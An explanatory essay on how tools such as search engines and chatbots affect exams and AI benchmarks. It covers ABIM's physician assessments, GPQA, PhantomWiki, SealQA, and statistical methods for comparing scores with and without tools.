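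Two of the researchers sorted the questions into those that needed only recall and those that needed some understanding or application. Average scores rose from 73.0% to 88.7% on the recall questions and from 70.4% to 84.4% on the others. The gains are similar in percentage points, but students have less room to improve as they get closer to 100%. The rate of wrong answers fell by 58% on recall questions and 47% on the others. Davies and colleagues compared the odds of a correct answer, which also takes the room for improvement into account, and found that the internet helped more with recall.

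The weakness of this comparison is that different students took different exams. Only 16 questions appeared in both exams, so the 2020 questions may have been easier, although the examiners set the same pass mark. Nobody supervised the students at home, and some may have helped each other.

The paper's confidence interval for the difference between the two kinds of question is also too narrow, because the analysis treats every answer as an independent trial and ignores how much the questions vary in difficulty. After accounting for that variation, the extra gain on recall questions was 1.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 4, so another set of questions could easily have reversed it. It is plausible that search engines help most with recall, but this study only weakly supports the idea.

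The overall rise was not due to chance, and it included the questions on understanding. Davies and colleagues suggest that students sometimes get these questions wrong in a closed-book exam because they have forgotten a fact, even though they could have applied it. If so, access to facts would make the exam a better measure of understanding. But when the college had earlier switched its final-year students to open-book exams, the median mark stayed the same, so open-book exams don't always raise marks.

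Checking how consistently students perform from one question to the next may not settle which tools to allow. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, was 0.91 for the closed-book exam and 0.94 for the open-book one. Davies and colleagues point out that students' answers may become more alike because they run the same searches and find the same pages, which would make the scores look more reliable without measuring the students any better.

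### Measuring students and helping them learn

How well an open-book exam measures what students can do doesn't depend on whether they learn more from it. People often defend open-book exams by saying that students do learn more, and that may be a good reason for a teacher to use one.

Only a minority of the research has been about measurement. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies from before mid-2013. Thirty covered exam performance and 24 covered what students gained from being tested, but only five covered the statistical quality of the exams or the practicalities of running them. Students took longer over open-book exams, and the studies of performance tended to favour closed-book ones, particularly when students had prepared more for them.

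Allowing a book could lower students' marks, possibly because they study less when they expect to have it with them. If so, the choice of tools changes their ability before the exam starts. A one-off trial like ABIM's can't show how large this effect would be, although 43% of the physicians surveyed said they would spend less time preparing for an open-book exam.

Permzadian and Cho (2025), in *Does Test Format Affect Learning?*, combined 44 results from 3,499 people and found that learning differed between the two formats by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. They conclude that the formats are about equally effective, but the confidence interval runs from −0.75 to 0.32, so one format could have a large advantage or the other a modest one. Their separate review, *Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book)* (2025), found that people forgot less after closed-book tests,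 though students preferred open-book ones. A teacher could therefore reasonably give closed-book quizzes during a course to help students remember the material, and an open-book exam at the end to see how well they can use it.

### When the tool can answer the question

"Open-book" covers very different tools. In one version of Cambridge's international literature exam for 16-year-olds, students may bring a clean copy of the play. Walland (2025), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments*, had assessors examine 34 essays on what makes Iago so fascinating in *Othello*, half of them by students who had the text. The essays by students with the text referred to the play slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. A copy of *Othello* supplies quotations but leaves the student to work out an argument about Iago,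 whereas a chatbot can write the whole essay, including the quotations and the argument.

In ABIM's trial, UpToDate was closer to the copy of *Othello*, because a physician had to work out what was probably wrong with the patient, find the right article and decide which part of it applied. Someone with a chatbot can skip these steps by pasting in the whole case.

This would have a very different effect on discrimination. An examinee who would get a fraction $s$ of the questions right alone, passes a random fraction $d$ of them to a chatbot that gets a fraction $c$ right, and always accepts its answer, can expect to score

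$$(1-d)s + dc$$

Suppose Paul would score 80% on an exam alone and Ruth would score 50%. If each passes half the questions to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, Paul gets 85% and Ruth gets 70%, so the gap between them falls from 30 points to 15. If they both pass on every question, they both get 90%, and their scores no longer show any difference between them. If only Ruth uses the chatbot, and uses it for every question, she beats Paul by 90% to 80%.

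Able examinees might still do better by catching the chatbot's mistakes. But if it is right 90% of the time, they can do so on only 10% of the questions. A time limit doesn't help much either, because the chatbot can answer within seconds.

The 2017 result doesn't carry over to chatbots, because Lipner and colleagues didn't test a tool that could take the exam itself. They showed that an exam for experienced physicians stayed as informative as before when the physicians could use a particular reference work under a particular time limit.

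### ABIM's rules on AI

ABIM now offers most physicians a choice of two assessments, described in *Your Assessment Options*. They can take an exam of up to 240 questions every ten years at a test centre, with UpToDate as the only resource. Or they can take the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA) wherever they have an internet connection, answering 30 questions a quarter. They get five minutes for each LKA question and may use any resource except another person. More than 92,000 physicians have chosen the LKA.

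*Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (Gray, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists AI tools among the permitted resources. All but one of its authors work for ABIM. At a meeting in May 2026, ABIM's president, Furman McDonald, said that physicians may consult whatever they would use in practice, other than a person, but may not copy full questions and answer choices into an AI tool. ABIM (2026) cites copyright and the test's code of conduct as the reasons. In the code, ABIM forbids physicians to copy or transmit questions even "in part", which is stricter than McDonald's summary.

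The board also gives validity as a reason. *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* (McDonald, 2026) puts pasting a question into an AI tool in the same category as taking a screenshot or posting remembered questions on a forum. The main concern is that the next physician could end up in the same position as Ruth with her practice paper. The test then becomes worse at distinguishing physicians who have kept up to date from those who haven't (ABIM, *To Share or Not to Share*, 2025). The board looks for statistical signs that people have seen questions in advance. It has suspended a small number of physicians from the LKA for breaking its rules and made an even smaller number take a supervised exam instead. The American Board of Radiology similarly wanted to stop AI tools from putting its questions into the public domain (Podgorsak, *AI/ChatGPT Will Not Be Used To Generate OLA or Exam Content*,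 2024).

These are reasonable grounds for the rule, but they leave out the physician taking the test now. Omar could ask a chatbot, in his own words, which antibiotic to give a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has burning on urination but no fever. McDonald's summary seems to permit this, though the code might not, because it also forbids adapting questions. Omar would have done a little of the work by picking out the relevant facts, but otherwise his score would reflect the chatbot's knowledge as much as if he had pasted the question.

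It is also hard to see why a test should allow a chatbot but not a colleague. Doctors consult colleagues every day, so the aim of matching real practice can't fully explain the rule. Banning help from other people makes sense if the score is meant to measure the physician alone, but then a chatbot that answers the whole question should be banned too.

ABIM could reply that it can't see what physicians do at home, and that a ban on AI would mostly penalise the honest ones. Doctors also increasingly use AI at work, and McDonald told the same meeting that the board may one day assess whether they use it responsibly. These are good arguments for allowing chatbots, and they also support reading an LKA score as a measure of the physician together with whatever tools he or she used.

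### Do the scores predict better care?

ABIM has evidence linking LKA scores to what physicians do for patients. The most direct evidence on prescribing is a study of endocrinologists in *JAMA Network Open*, which ABIM described in October 2026. In 2019 the American Diabetes Association encouraged doctors to prescribe two classes of drug, SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists, to people with type 2 diabetes at high risk of heart or kidney disease. Between 2018 and 2022, prescribing of SGLT2 inhibitors rose by 11.4 percentage points more for these patients than for other people with type 2 diabetes.

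That increase was over 30% larger among patients whose endocrinologists had first-year LKA scores in the top quarter than among patients whose endocrinologists scored in the bottom quarter. For GLP-1 drugs, the increase was only 2.4 points, and the study found no link between it and the scores.

This is evidence for what Kane called extrapolation, from exam questions to the work itself. It doesn't show that scores predict later prescribing, because ABIM only began offering the LKA to endocrinologists in 2022, so the scores came at the end of the prescribing period or after it. High scorers may also have worked in clinics that adopted new drugs sooner. The lack of any link for the GLP-1 drugs is another reason to be cautious about the result.

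Larger studies of other kinds of care found similar results. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) covers 7,089 general internists and nearly 900,000 patients. Of the patients whose internists scored in the top quarter, 28.6% received at least one test or treatment of little benefit, compared with 31% of those whose internists scored in the bottom quarter. ABIM (2025) also reported that hospital patients were less likely to die within a week of admission if their physicians had high scores.

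The physicians in these two studies took the LKA mostly in 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were new and much less capable. Their scores probably reflect what they knew and what they could find in reference works. A physician who gets the same score today by copying a chatbot's answers may treat patients quite differently, unless she also follows its advice at work.

### A rule for choosing tools

An examiner can decide most cases by naming the step the examinee is being scored on. If examinees will have a tool in the situation the score is meant to predict, the examiner should allow it, unless the tool can do that step by itself. In that case, the examiner should either exclude the tool or report the score as a joint result of the examinee and the tool.

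Examiners can check whether to allow a tool by giving the questions to somebody who has the tool but knows nothing about the subject. If a person with no medical training can pass a prescribing exam with a chatbot, then a doctor's pass with a chatbot is little evidence that the doctor understands prescribing.

Everyone should also get the same tool. Davies and colleagues cite research showing that skill at searching the internet tends to follow social inequalities, such as differences in parents' education. Some students may therefore lose marks because they are unfamiliar with a tool that others have used for years. A short practice session would help.

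If an exam tests whether a person can choose a safe antibiotic for a pregnant woman, they can have a calculator, because calculating the dose from her weight is a separate step. The examiner should not allow one if the exam is meant to show whether a nurse can work out a dose when the computers are down. The same reasoning applies to a model, but the examiner needs to check what the model's "calculator" can do. Developers often give a model a tool that runs any code the model writes, which lets it solve some puzzles by trying every possibility. If the test is about reasoning through the puzzle, the tool should only do arithmetic.

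An examiner can let a person use a search engine if the exam is about prescribing in a clinic, where doctors can look things up, and if the answers aren't online. A search engine that also writes answers with AI counts as a chatbot here, so the examiner should turn that feature off or provide a fixed reference work, as ABIM does at its test centres. A fixed collection of pages is also better for testing a model, because the web changes and two models tested a month apart may not have had the same tool.

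A chatbot can choose the antibiotic by itself, so an examiner who wants to assess the person should leave it out or limit it to jobs such as finding a passage in the drug reference. If the hospital plans to have doctors and chatbots work together, the examiner should allow the chatbot and report a joint score. When a model is being tested, the equivalent of the chatbot is another AI model. A small, cheap model that can send difficult questions to a large one may get an excellent score, but a customer who buys only the small model won't get that performance. An agent that hands parts of a task to copies of itself doesn't have this problem, although it uses more computation.

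### Budgets of time and computation

A tool can help a little or decide the result, depending on how much an examinee can use it. The limit on its use is therefore part of the test conditions, and examiners should have a reason for the limit they choose and publish it with the score.

For people, the main limit on looking things up is time. In 2025 ABIM raised the LKA's limit from four minutes a question to five, although physicians were taking slightly less than two on average. ABIM's *LKA Enhancements in 2025* (2024) says physicians who disliked the old limit most often complained that it restricted how much they could learn while answering. That complaint is about learning, and the extra minute may affect measurement differently. At the pace of the 2016 trial, five minutes is enough to look up every question, so physicians no longer have to choose which ones to answer from memory.

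A time limit is a poor way to restrict a model, because the same run takes longer on slow or busy hardware. A limit on the number of tool calls, the amount of text the model may produce, or the total cost is better. If the model calls other models, their computation should also count towards the limit.

Extra attempts can make a weak model look strong. If each independent attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

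$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

so a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. This helps only if something shows the model which attempt worked. A programmer's automatic tests might do that, but a patient with a kidney infection can't take ten prescriptions to see which is best.

The intended use is usually the best guide to the budget. If a hospital needs an answer within a minute and will pay a few cents for it, a score from a model that searched for an hour at a cost of $50 describes a system the hospital will never use. When the use is uncertain, the examiner can test at several budgets and publish all the scores. The examiner should also count runs that reached the limit separately, because naming the wrong drug and running out of money before answering need different fixes.

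## Writing questions that cannot simply be looked up

An examiner who allows a search engine needs questions that a search alone can't answer. Making questions harder isn't enough, because a question that nearly everyone gets wrong can still test only retrieval. For example, few people know who was mayor of Oslo in 1911, and those who do have just remembered the name.

### Keeping the questions that outsiders miss

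In 2023 Rein and colleagues built the GPQA benchmark, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Two other experts in the same field then answered each question. Three skilled people from other fields also answered it, and they could use the whole web.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts scored 65% and the outsiders, who spent over half an hour on each question, scored 34%. Guessing at random would score 25%, so the outsiders knew or found only about 12% of the answers.

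The best-known part of GPQA is Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts could answer and at most one of the three outsiders got right. Three people are a weak filter, because a question will still pass half the time if each outsider has an even chance of finding the answer online.

In a post on New York University's website, one of the developers puts the cost at about $120,000, or roughly two hours of expert time per question at nearly $100 an hour. The answer key is still imperfect. When experts disagreed with the question writer, they admitted they were wrong in only a quarter of cases, which leaves up to 26% of the original questions in doubt. The developer expects far fewer errors in Diamond, and argues that a flawed benchmark is still useful until models' scores approach the percentage of questions that are sound. Beyond that point, a model may be gaining marks by predicting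 the question writers' mistakes.

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. In September 2026 the top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) was 95.45%, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. Benchmarks often become too easy for new models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that developers meant to last for years but that models saturated in months.

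The experts' 65% covers all the questions the developers collected, whereas the models' 95% is for Diamond, which leaves out most of the questions that experts got wrong. The 30-point difference is therefore not a measure of how much better the models are.

Passing the filter also doesn't show that a question needs reasoning. One sample question that Vals AI prints asks which of several mitochondrial proteins is least likely to carry a mutation that a father passes to his children. The answer is NADH dehydrogenase 2, because it is the only one of these proteins whose gene is in the mitochondria's own DNA, which children get from their mothers. Someone who knows where the gene is has almost nothing left to work out. An outsider may fail because they don't know that fact or don't know what to search for. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues similarly that the questions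 test information retrieval beyond what search engines can do.

That claim is too broad. Another sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. The examinee has to know that the energy of a short-lived state is uncertain, estimate that uncertainty and compare it with the options. GPQA includes both kinds of question, so a total score doesn't show how much of either ability a model has.

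### Using unpublished problems

A search can't find an answer that nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 problems with unpublished answers from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve.

Some problems came from the specialist's unpublished research notes. More often, the specialist took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed something in it. For example, an earlier paper had worked out a model of a black hole in five dimensions, and one problem is to find the result in four. The examinee has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where the equations are harder to solve numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day.

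The researchers wanted answers that a computer could mark. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the researchers supplied values for the quantities and asked for a number.

They ran five agents once each, with and without web search:

| Agent's model | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
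| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web search cost $116, or about $2.30 a problem. Models have improved quickly. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that models mostly failed the paper's research-level problems, though these differed from the ones Astra was given.

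Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in the human solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases.

When an examinee is as good as the person who wrote the answer key, a disagreement between the examinee's answer and the key may be the key's error. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions and the examinee on 2%, and their errors are unrelated. The key will be at fault in about 70% of their disagreements. Expert re-grading in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) exposed faults in leading physics benchmarks. A second expert should solve each problem independently before the test, because otherwise the best examinees lose the most marks to a bad key.

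Agents can still draw on memory when a problem's answer is unpublished. Many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature, and the agents often reproduced these without looking them up. The scores therefore don't measure reasoning separately from knowledge, though that isn't a flaw if the test is meant to show whether an agent can do a physicist's calculations.

On the black-hole problem, two weaker agents, Gemini and GLM, used the published five-dimensional formulas, which no longer applied. Ruth made the same kind of mistake when she remembered nitrofurantoin and gave it to the woman with a fever.

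The method depends on specialists who will hand over a day's work and agree not to publish it. Some of them used AI tools to solve their problems, so the researchers can't rule out that answers leaked. The problems are now public, and developers may train later models on them unless they take care not to. Examiners can delay this by keeping some problems private, but then outsiders can't check the answers.

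### Changing the numbers, names or premises

Altering an existing problem takes less work than writing a new one. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. A problem in which Sofia picks 14 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday becomes a template, and a computer fills in new names and numbers and recalculates the answer. According to the summary in *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025), leading models did significantly worse after minor or even meaningless changes. Adding that three of the apples were green would be a meaningless change, because it doesn't affect the total.

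A drop like that is good evidence that a model had learned the wording of the test. But if there is no drop, the model may still have learned a recipe. Every version of Sofia's problem has the same solution, $n + 2n$, so an examinee who has seen the pattern will find a version with new numbers familiar and can solve it the same way.

More recent models seem to cope well with such changes. Wizwand's *Scientific Question Answering on GPQA Diamond (VeRA-E)* reports that 16 models in January 2026 averaged 79.27% on the original questions and 79.42% on altered ones. On average, then, these models didn't depend on the exact text of the questions. A few of them may have, and the averages can't show whether the models reasoned or recognised a type of problem.

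Changing a premise is a stronger test because the old method may stop working. Moving the pregnant patient from 22 weeks to 39 changes one number but rules out the drug in the answer key. Of the 106 problems in *PHYRD* (2026), 63 require a model to derive a published result in theoretical physics. The other 43 change the conditions of the theory and require the model to work out what follows.

Premise changes take a lot of effort because no template can supply the new answer. An expert has to work it out and check that the altered problem still makes sense. These changes can also fail if they are too easy to spot. For example, if every altered question mentions a fever, examinees will learn to look for one.

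### Inventing a world

Changing real-world facts one at a time soon leads to contradictions, so Gong and colleagues use only invented people. They give the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also require changing Beethoven's biography, since the two might have met in 1787.

The program PhantomWiki generates family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies for as many characters as the examiner wants. It uses templates to write a short article about each character, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." It then builds questions by nesting one relation inside another, as in "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" Because the articles mention no relatives beyond immediate family, the examinee has to find David's friend, then the friend's siblings, then their sons. A logic program works out every correct answer from the underlying facts, so nobody has to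 write an answer key.

Fifty characters can be friends in more than $10^{368}$ different combinations, so an examiner can make a new world for every test. An ordinary machine with eight processor cores took about six minutes to generate a world of 100,000 people with its questions.

The examiner can vary the number of reasoning steps and the number of articles separately, which helps to show whether a model fails at reasoning or at finding the right page. Some questions have several correct names, so the score combines the share $p$ of the model's names that are correct with the share $r$ of the correct names that it gave:

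$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

GPT-4o, reasoning step by step with all the articles in its prompt, scored 51% when there were 50 characters and 41% when there were 500. With 5,000 characters, the articles no longer fitted in the prompt. A version that fetched four articles once, before it started to answer, scored at most 10%, but an agent that could search as it went scored 37%. Fetching only at the start fails because the examinee can't look up the family of David's friend before learning who the friend is.

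These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are little evidence of how current ones would do. PhantomWiki also has a limitation that better models won't remove. It generates new worlds each time, but the questions in the experiment came from only 50 templates. A developer could train a model on thousands of generated worlds until following family relations became routine. The model would then score well without showing that it could reason about anything else.

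*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) started with real facts and changed the names. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. This produced two sets of over 6,000 articles with the same structure, one about the real world and one about an invented copy. A question about the real world might be "Who is the actor Ryan Reynolds's city of birth named after?" The answer is George Vancouver. In the copy, the same question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis.

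Having both versions allows a subtraction. If a model scores $P_R$ on the real questions and $P_S$ on the invented ones, the advantage it gets from remembered knowledge is

$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

Without any articles, the models scored about 20 on the real questions and nearly 0 on the invented ones, which confirmed that the invented questions can't be answered from memory. When the models received the right articles mixed with some irrelevant ones, they did at least as well on the invented questions as on the real ones. Evidently they could reason about an unfamiliar world once someone had found the evidence for them.

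When the models were limited to a single search, though, their advantage on the real questions grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because both gained more on those questions than on the invented ones. Alternating between searching and reasoning reduced the advantage but didn't remove it. The search system, which used a language model, was worse at finding articles about invented people. A low score on an invented world may therefore be the result of a search tool that handles unfamiliar names badly.

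Questions about invented worlds still rely on general knowledge, such as what a university is. A good score on them doesn't show that an examinee knows anything about the real world, which would be a serious omission in a test for doctors.

### Choosing questions on which search results mislead

The opposite approach is to let examinees use the real web and ask questions on which it is unreliable. For example, a regulator may have lowered the maximum dose of a drug last year, while dozens of websites still give the old one. Examinees will probably get the right answer if they compare the dates of the pages, but not if they copy the top result.

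For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for which search results conflict or don't help. Some ask about people or events that are easy to confuse, some need sources in other languages, and some contain a false assumption. Six researchers spent eight months on them, averaging more than an hour per question.

The hardest 111 questions make up a subset called Seal-0. The researchers tried each question 10 to 15 times on several models, including GPT-4.1, and kept it only if every model failed every time. The zero accuracy that gives the subset its name is therefore partly a result of the selection. A model that can answer a question 10% of the time will fail 15 times in a row about one time in five. Questions with wrong answer keys will also pass this filter, so human reviewers had to check the sources for every answer.

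On the full set, GPT-5 scored 37.8% without search and 63.8% with it. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 22.4% to 11.0% with search, though it couldn't run its own searches and only received Google results in its prompt.

Scores on Seal-0 have risen since GPT-5's 43.2%, but not to the levels on GPQA Diamond. Kimi K2.5 leads LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard with 57.4%. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.2% for its system of cooperating agents, 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between 57.4% and 56.2% is about one question, and the conditions also differ. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 53.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older and smaller than Opus 4.6, and warns that some of its scores differ greatly from those other organisations have published. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may well do better.

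Fairly recent models still do worse when evidence is misleading or inconvenient. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares six companies' flagship models on questions with clean evidence and with buried evidence. All six scored lower with buried evidence, with drops ranging from 4.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 17.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.5 points on clean evidence but trailed it by one point on buried evidence, so the model that does better on an easy search test may do worse on a hard one.

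Questions like these test only one kind of reasoning, judgement about sources, and they need constant maintenance. About a quarter of the answers in SealQA change within a year, and another 44% change over several years. A website may also correct its mistake, which makes a difficult question easy without the examiner noticing.

### Rewriting a question about a drug interaction

Suppose a pharmacy school includes this question in an exam: "A patient takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. Can she safely take the antibiotic clarithromycin as well?" She can't, because clarithromycin blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. The simvastatin then builds up in her blood and can severely damage her muscles. Anyone who types the two drug names into a search engine will find the warning, and a language model will almost certainly produce it without searching.

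Asking why the combination is dangerous doesn't help much, because the same pages explain it. Nor does replacing simvastatin with another well-known drug. The examiner can instead invent two drugs, after checking that no real product has either name, and give the examinee a fact sheet:

- The patient takes 20 mg of dorvane a day. A liver enzyme removes 80% of the drug and the kidneys remove the rest.
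- Dorvane is safe at up to three times the blood level that 20 mg a day normally produces.
- The patient now needs pelticin for several months. Pelticin completely blocks the enzyme but doesn't affect the kidneys.

The question is whether she should keep taking 20 mg of dorvane, take a lower dose (and if so, what the maximum is), or switch to another drug.

Once the level in her blood is steady, her body removes dorvane as fast as she takes it. If the enzyme normally does a fraction $f$ of the work and pelticin blocks a fraction $b$ of the enzyme's activity, the level rises by a factor of

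$$\frac{1}{1 - fb}$$

Here $f = 0.8$ and $b = 1$, so the level would be five times normal. The limit is three times normal, so she can take at most $20 \times 3/5 = 12$ mg a day.

No website has this answer, but the question follows a familiar pattern. When one drug blocks the removal of another, pharmacists usually lower the dose of the second. An examinee could choose "take less" out of habit, although 12 mg would be hard to guess. Two variants test whether the examinee has understood the case.

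In one, the enzyme removes only 60% of the dorvane. Blocking it raises her level to 2.5 times normal, which is within the limit, so she can keep taking 20 mg. In the other, dorvane does nothing until the enzyme converts it into its active form. With the enzyme blocked, the drug won't work at any dose, so she needs a different one.

The examiner should score the three cases as a set. Someone who always lowers the dose will get one case right, and someone who guesses among the three actions has a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three right.

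The fact sheet removes the need to search. If the school wants to test searching too, it can put the facts on separate pages in a fixed collection, among pages on other invented drugs. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes a benchmark that works this way, called BrowseComp-Plus. It pairs complex questions with a fixed set of documents, some of which look relevant but don't help.

The new version no longer shows whether a student knows that simvastatin and clarithromycin interact. A pharmacist needs to know this, because she won't look up an interaction she doesn't suspect. The school should probably keep the old question in a closed-book part of the exam and use the new one where students can search.

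### Piloting both versions

Before using either version, the school can try them on 400 volunteers from a similar course. It assigns 100 at random to each combination of version and condition, and everyone who gets the reasoning version also gets the fact sheet. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Version | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin and clarithromycin | 35% | 95% |
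| Dorvane and pelticin | 55% | 60% |

Search raises scores by 60 points on the old version and by 5 on the new one. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the 5-point gain is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain that gain, but not the 60-point one. These results would support using the new version in an exam with search.

If search had raised scores on the new version from 55% to 90%, the examiner would need to read the search histories to see whether students had looked up how blocked enzymes affect blood levels and applied that to dorvane, or had copied an AI-written answer.

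A question may get low scores in both conditions because it is badly worded or its answer key is wrong, rather than because it needs deep reasoning. Two pharmacologists should answer it independently before the pilot, and the examiner should check that students who do well on the rest of the exam are more likely to get it right.

Giving a few people the question without the fact sheet is also a useful check. They should have no way to arrive at 12 mg. If many get that answer, either the question gives away too much or the answer has leaked.

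The examiner can also test a model under the same four conditions, running each at least 20 times because the model's answers vary. These runs measure how reliably that model answers, not how other models would do. The examiner should use a fixed collection of pages for the search condition, since a live search could send the unpublished question to outside companies before the exam.

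## Comparing results with and without tools

The dorvane pilot compared different groups of people on a single question. With a whole test, an examiner can learn more by giving the same examinee the same questions with and without tools, because the examiner can then see whether the tools changed the result on each question.

### Three conditions

In the basic design, the examinee answers every question with no tools, with the permitted tools, and with no tools but the necessary evidence supplied. The instructions, marking, and limits on time or computation should stay the same across all three.

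Suppose an AI agent takes a test of 200 questions about drug interactions. It gets 60 right with no tools, 130 with a search engine, and 160 when the examiner supplies the relevant passages.

The agent can answer 60 of the questions from memory, by reasoning or by luck. The increase of 70, from 60 to 130, estimates the net benefit of the search engine as this agent uses it. The further increase of 30, from 130 to 160, is roughly the number of questions the agent misses because it doesn't find the right passages or finds them among too much other text. It gets the other 40 wrong even when given the evidence, so better searching probably wouldn't help. It may have misread the passages or reasoned badly, or the answer key may be wrong.

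Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, turns this comparison into a fraction:

$$\frac{S_{\text{tools}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{supplied}} - S_{\text{none}}} = \frac{130 - 60}{160 - 60} = 0.7$$

The agent benefits 70% as much from searching as from having the evidence supplied. Calculating this requires its scores without tools, with search, and with the evidence supplied. Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 60% with documents. If one scores 10% without them and the other scores 50%, the documents add 50 percentage points to the first system's score and 10 to the second's.

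People are harder to test this way than models because they remember questions they have just answered, while a model doesn't remember earlier runs unless its software saves notes between them. ABIM's trial avoided the problem by assigning different physicians to each condition. An examiner with fewer volunteers can split the test into halves of similar difficulty and let one group search on the first half and the other group on the second.

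### Counting gains and losses

The net benefit of 70 questions hides some harm, which appears when the examiner compares the agent's two answers to each question:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 52 | 8 |
| Wrong without search | 78 | 62 |

With tools, the agent correctly answered 78 questions it had missed without them, but missed 8 it had previously answered correctly. This might happen if the agent starts with the right dose, then finds an out-of-date page and changes its answer.

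The gain is 35 percentage points, but another 200 questions on the same subject would give a slightly different figure. To estimate how different, the examiner can score each question +1 if the agent gained it, −1 if the agent lost it and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these scores is the gain:

$$\frac{78 - 8}{200} = 0.35$$

The square of each score is 1 if the result changed and 0 if it didn't, so the average square is $(78 + 8)/200 = 0.43$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or $0.43 - 0.35^2 = 0.3075$. The standard error of the gain is therefore

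$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3075}{200}} \approx 0.039$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, which is about 8 points, so the gain probably lies between 27 and 43 points.

If the examiner had used a different set of 200 questions for each condition, the margin would have been about 9 points. Using the same questions reduces the margin because some are easy or hard in both conditions, and their difficulty cancels out. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them are about the same drug, one good page could change the answers to all ten, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

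Some answers would change even without tools, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 16 questions right, two runs under identical conditions will differ on about eight of them, with about four apparent gains and four apparent losses. An examiner should therefore run each condition several times before attributing losses to the search engine.

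It also helps to check whether the agent used the tool on the questions where its result changed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues did this for two models that could crop and enlarge parts of an image, in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026). They tested the models repeatedly during training, with and without the tool. Most of the improvement also appeared when the models didn't have the tool. Training mainly made the tool less harmful, and did little to help the models use it to correct their mistakes. Someone who saw only the scores with the tool could easily have credited it with the whole improvement.

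### Adding irrelevant documents

Real searches return useful pages mixed with useless ones. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four conditions to measure the effect of that mixture. PhD students wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and listed the concepts, such as theorems and formulas, that each answer required. They then collected papers explaining those concepts, along with unhelpful papers on related topics. None of the collected papers contained the answer, and the models couldn't search the web.

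The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the 14 models and the average for all of them:

| Model | Question only | Concepts supplied | Relevant papers | Relevant and irrelevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of 14 | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

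Knowledge loss is the drop in score from having the concepts to having only the question, and it averaged 19.5 points. Replacing the concepts with the papers that explain them lowered scores by 12.5 points (the retrieval loss), and adding irrelevant papers lowered them by another 11.7 points (the noise loss). Confusingly, the paper also uses "retrieval loss" for the entire 24.2-point drop from the supplied concepts to the mix of relevant and irrelevant papers.

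Adding irrelevant papers lowered GPT-5.2's score by 0.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 14.6. Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the mixed papers than with no papers.

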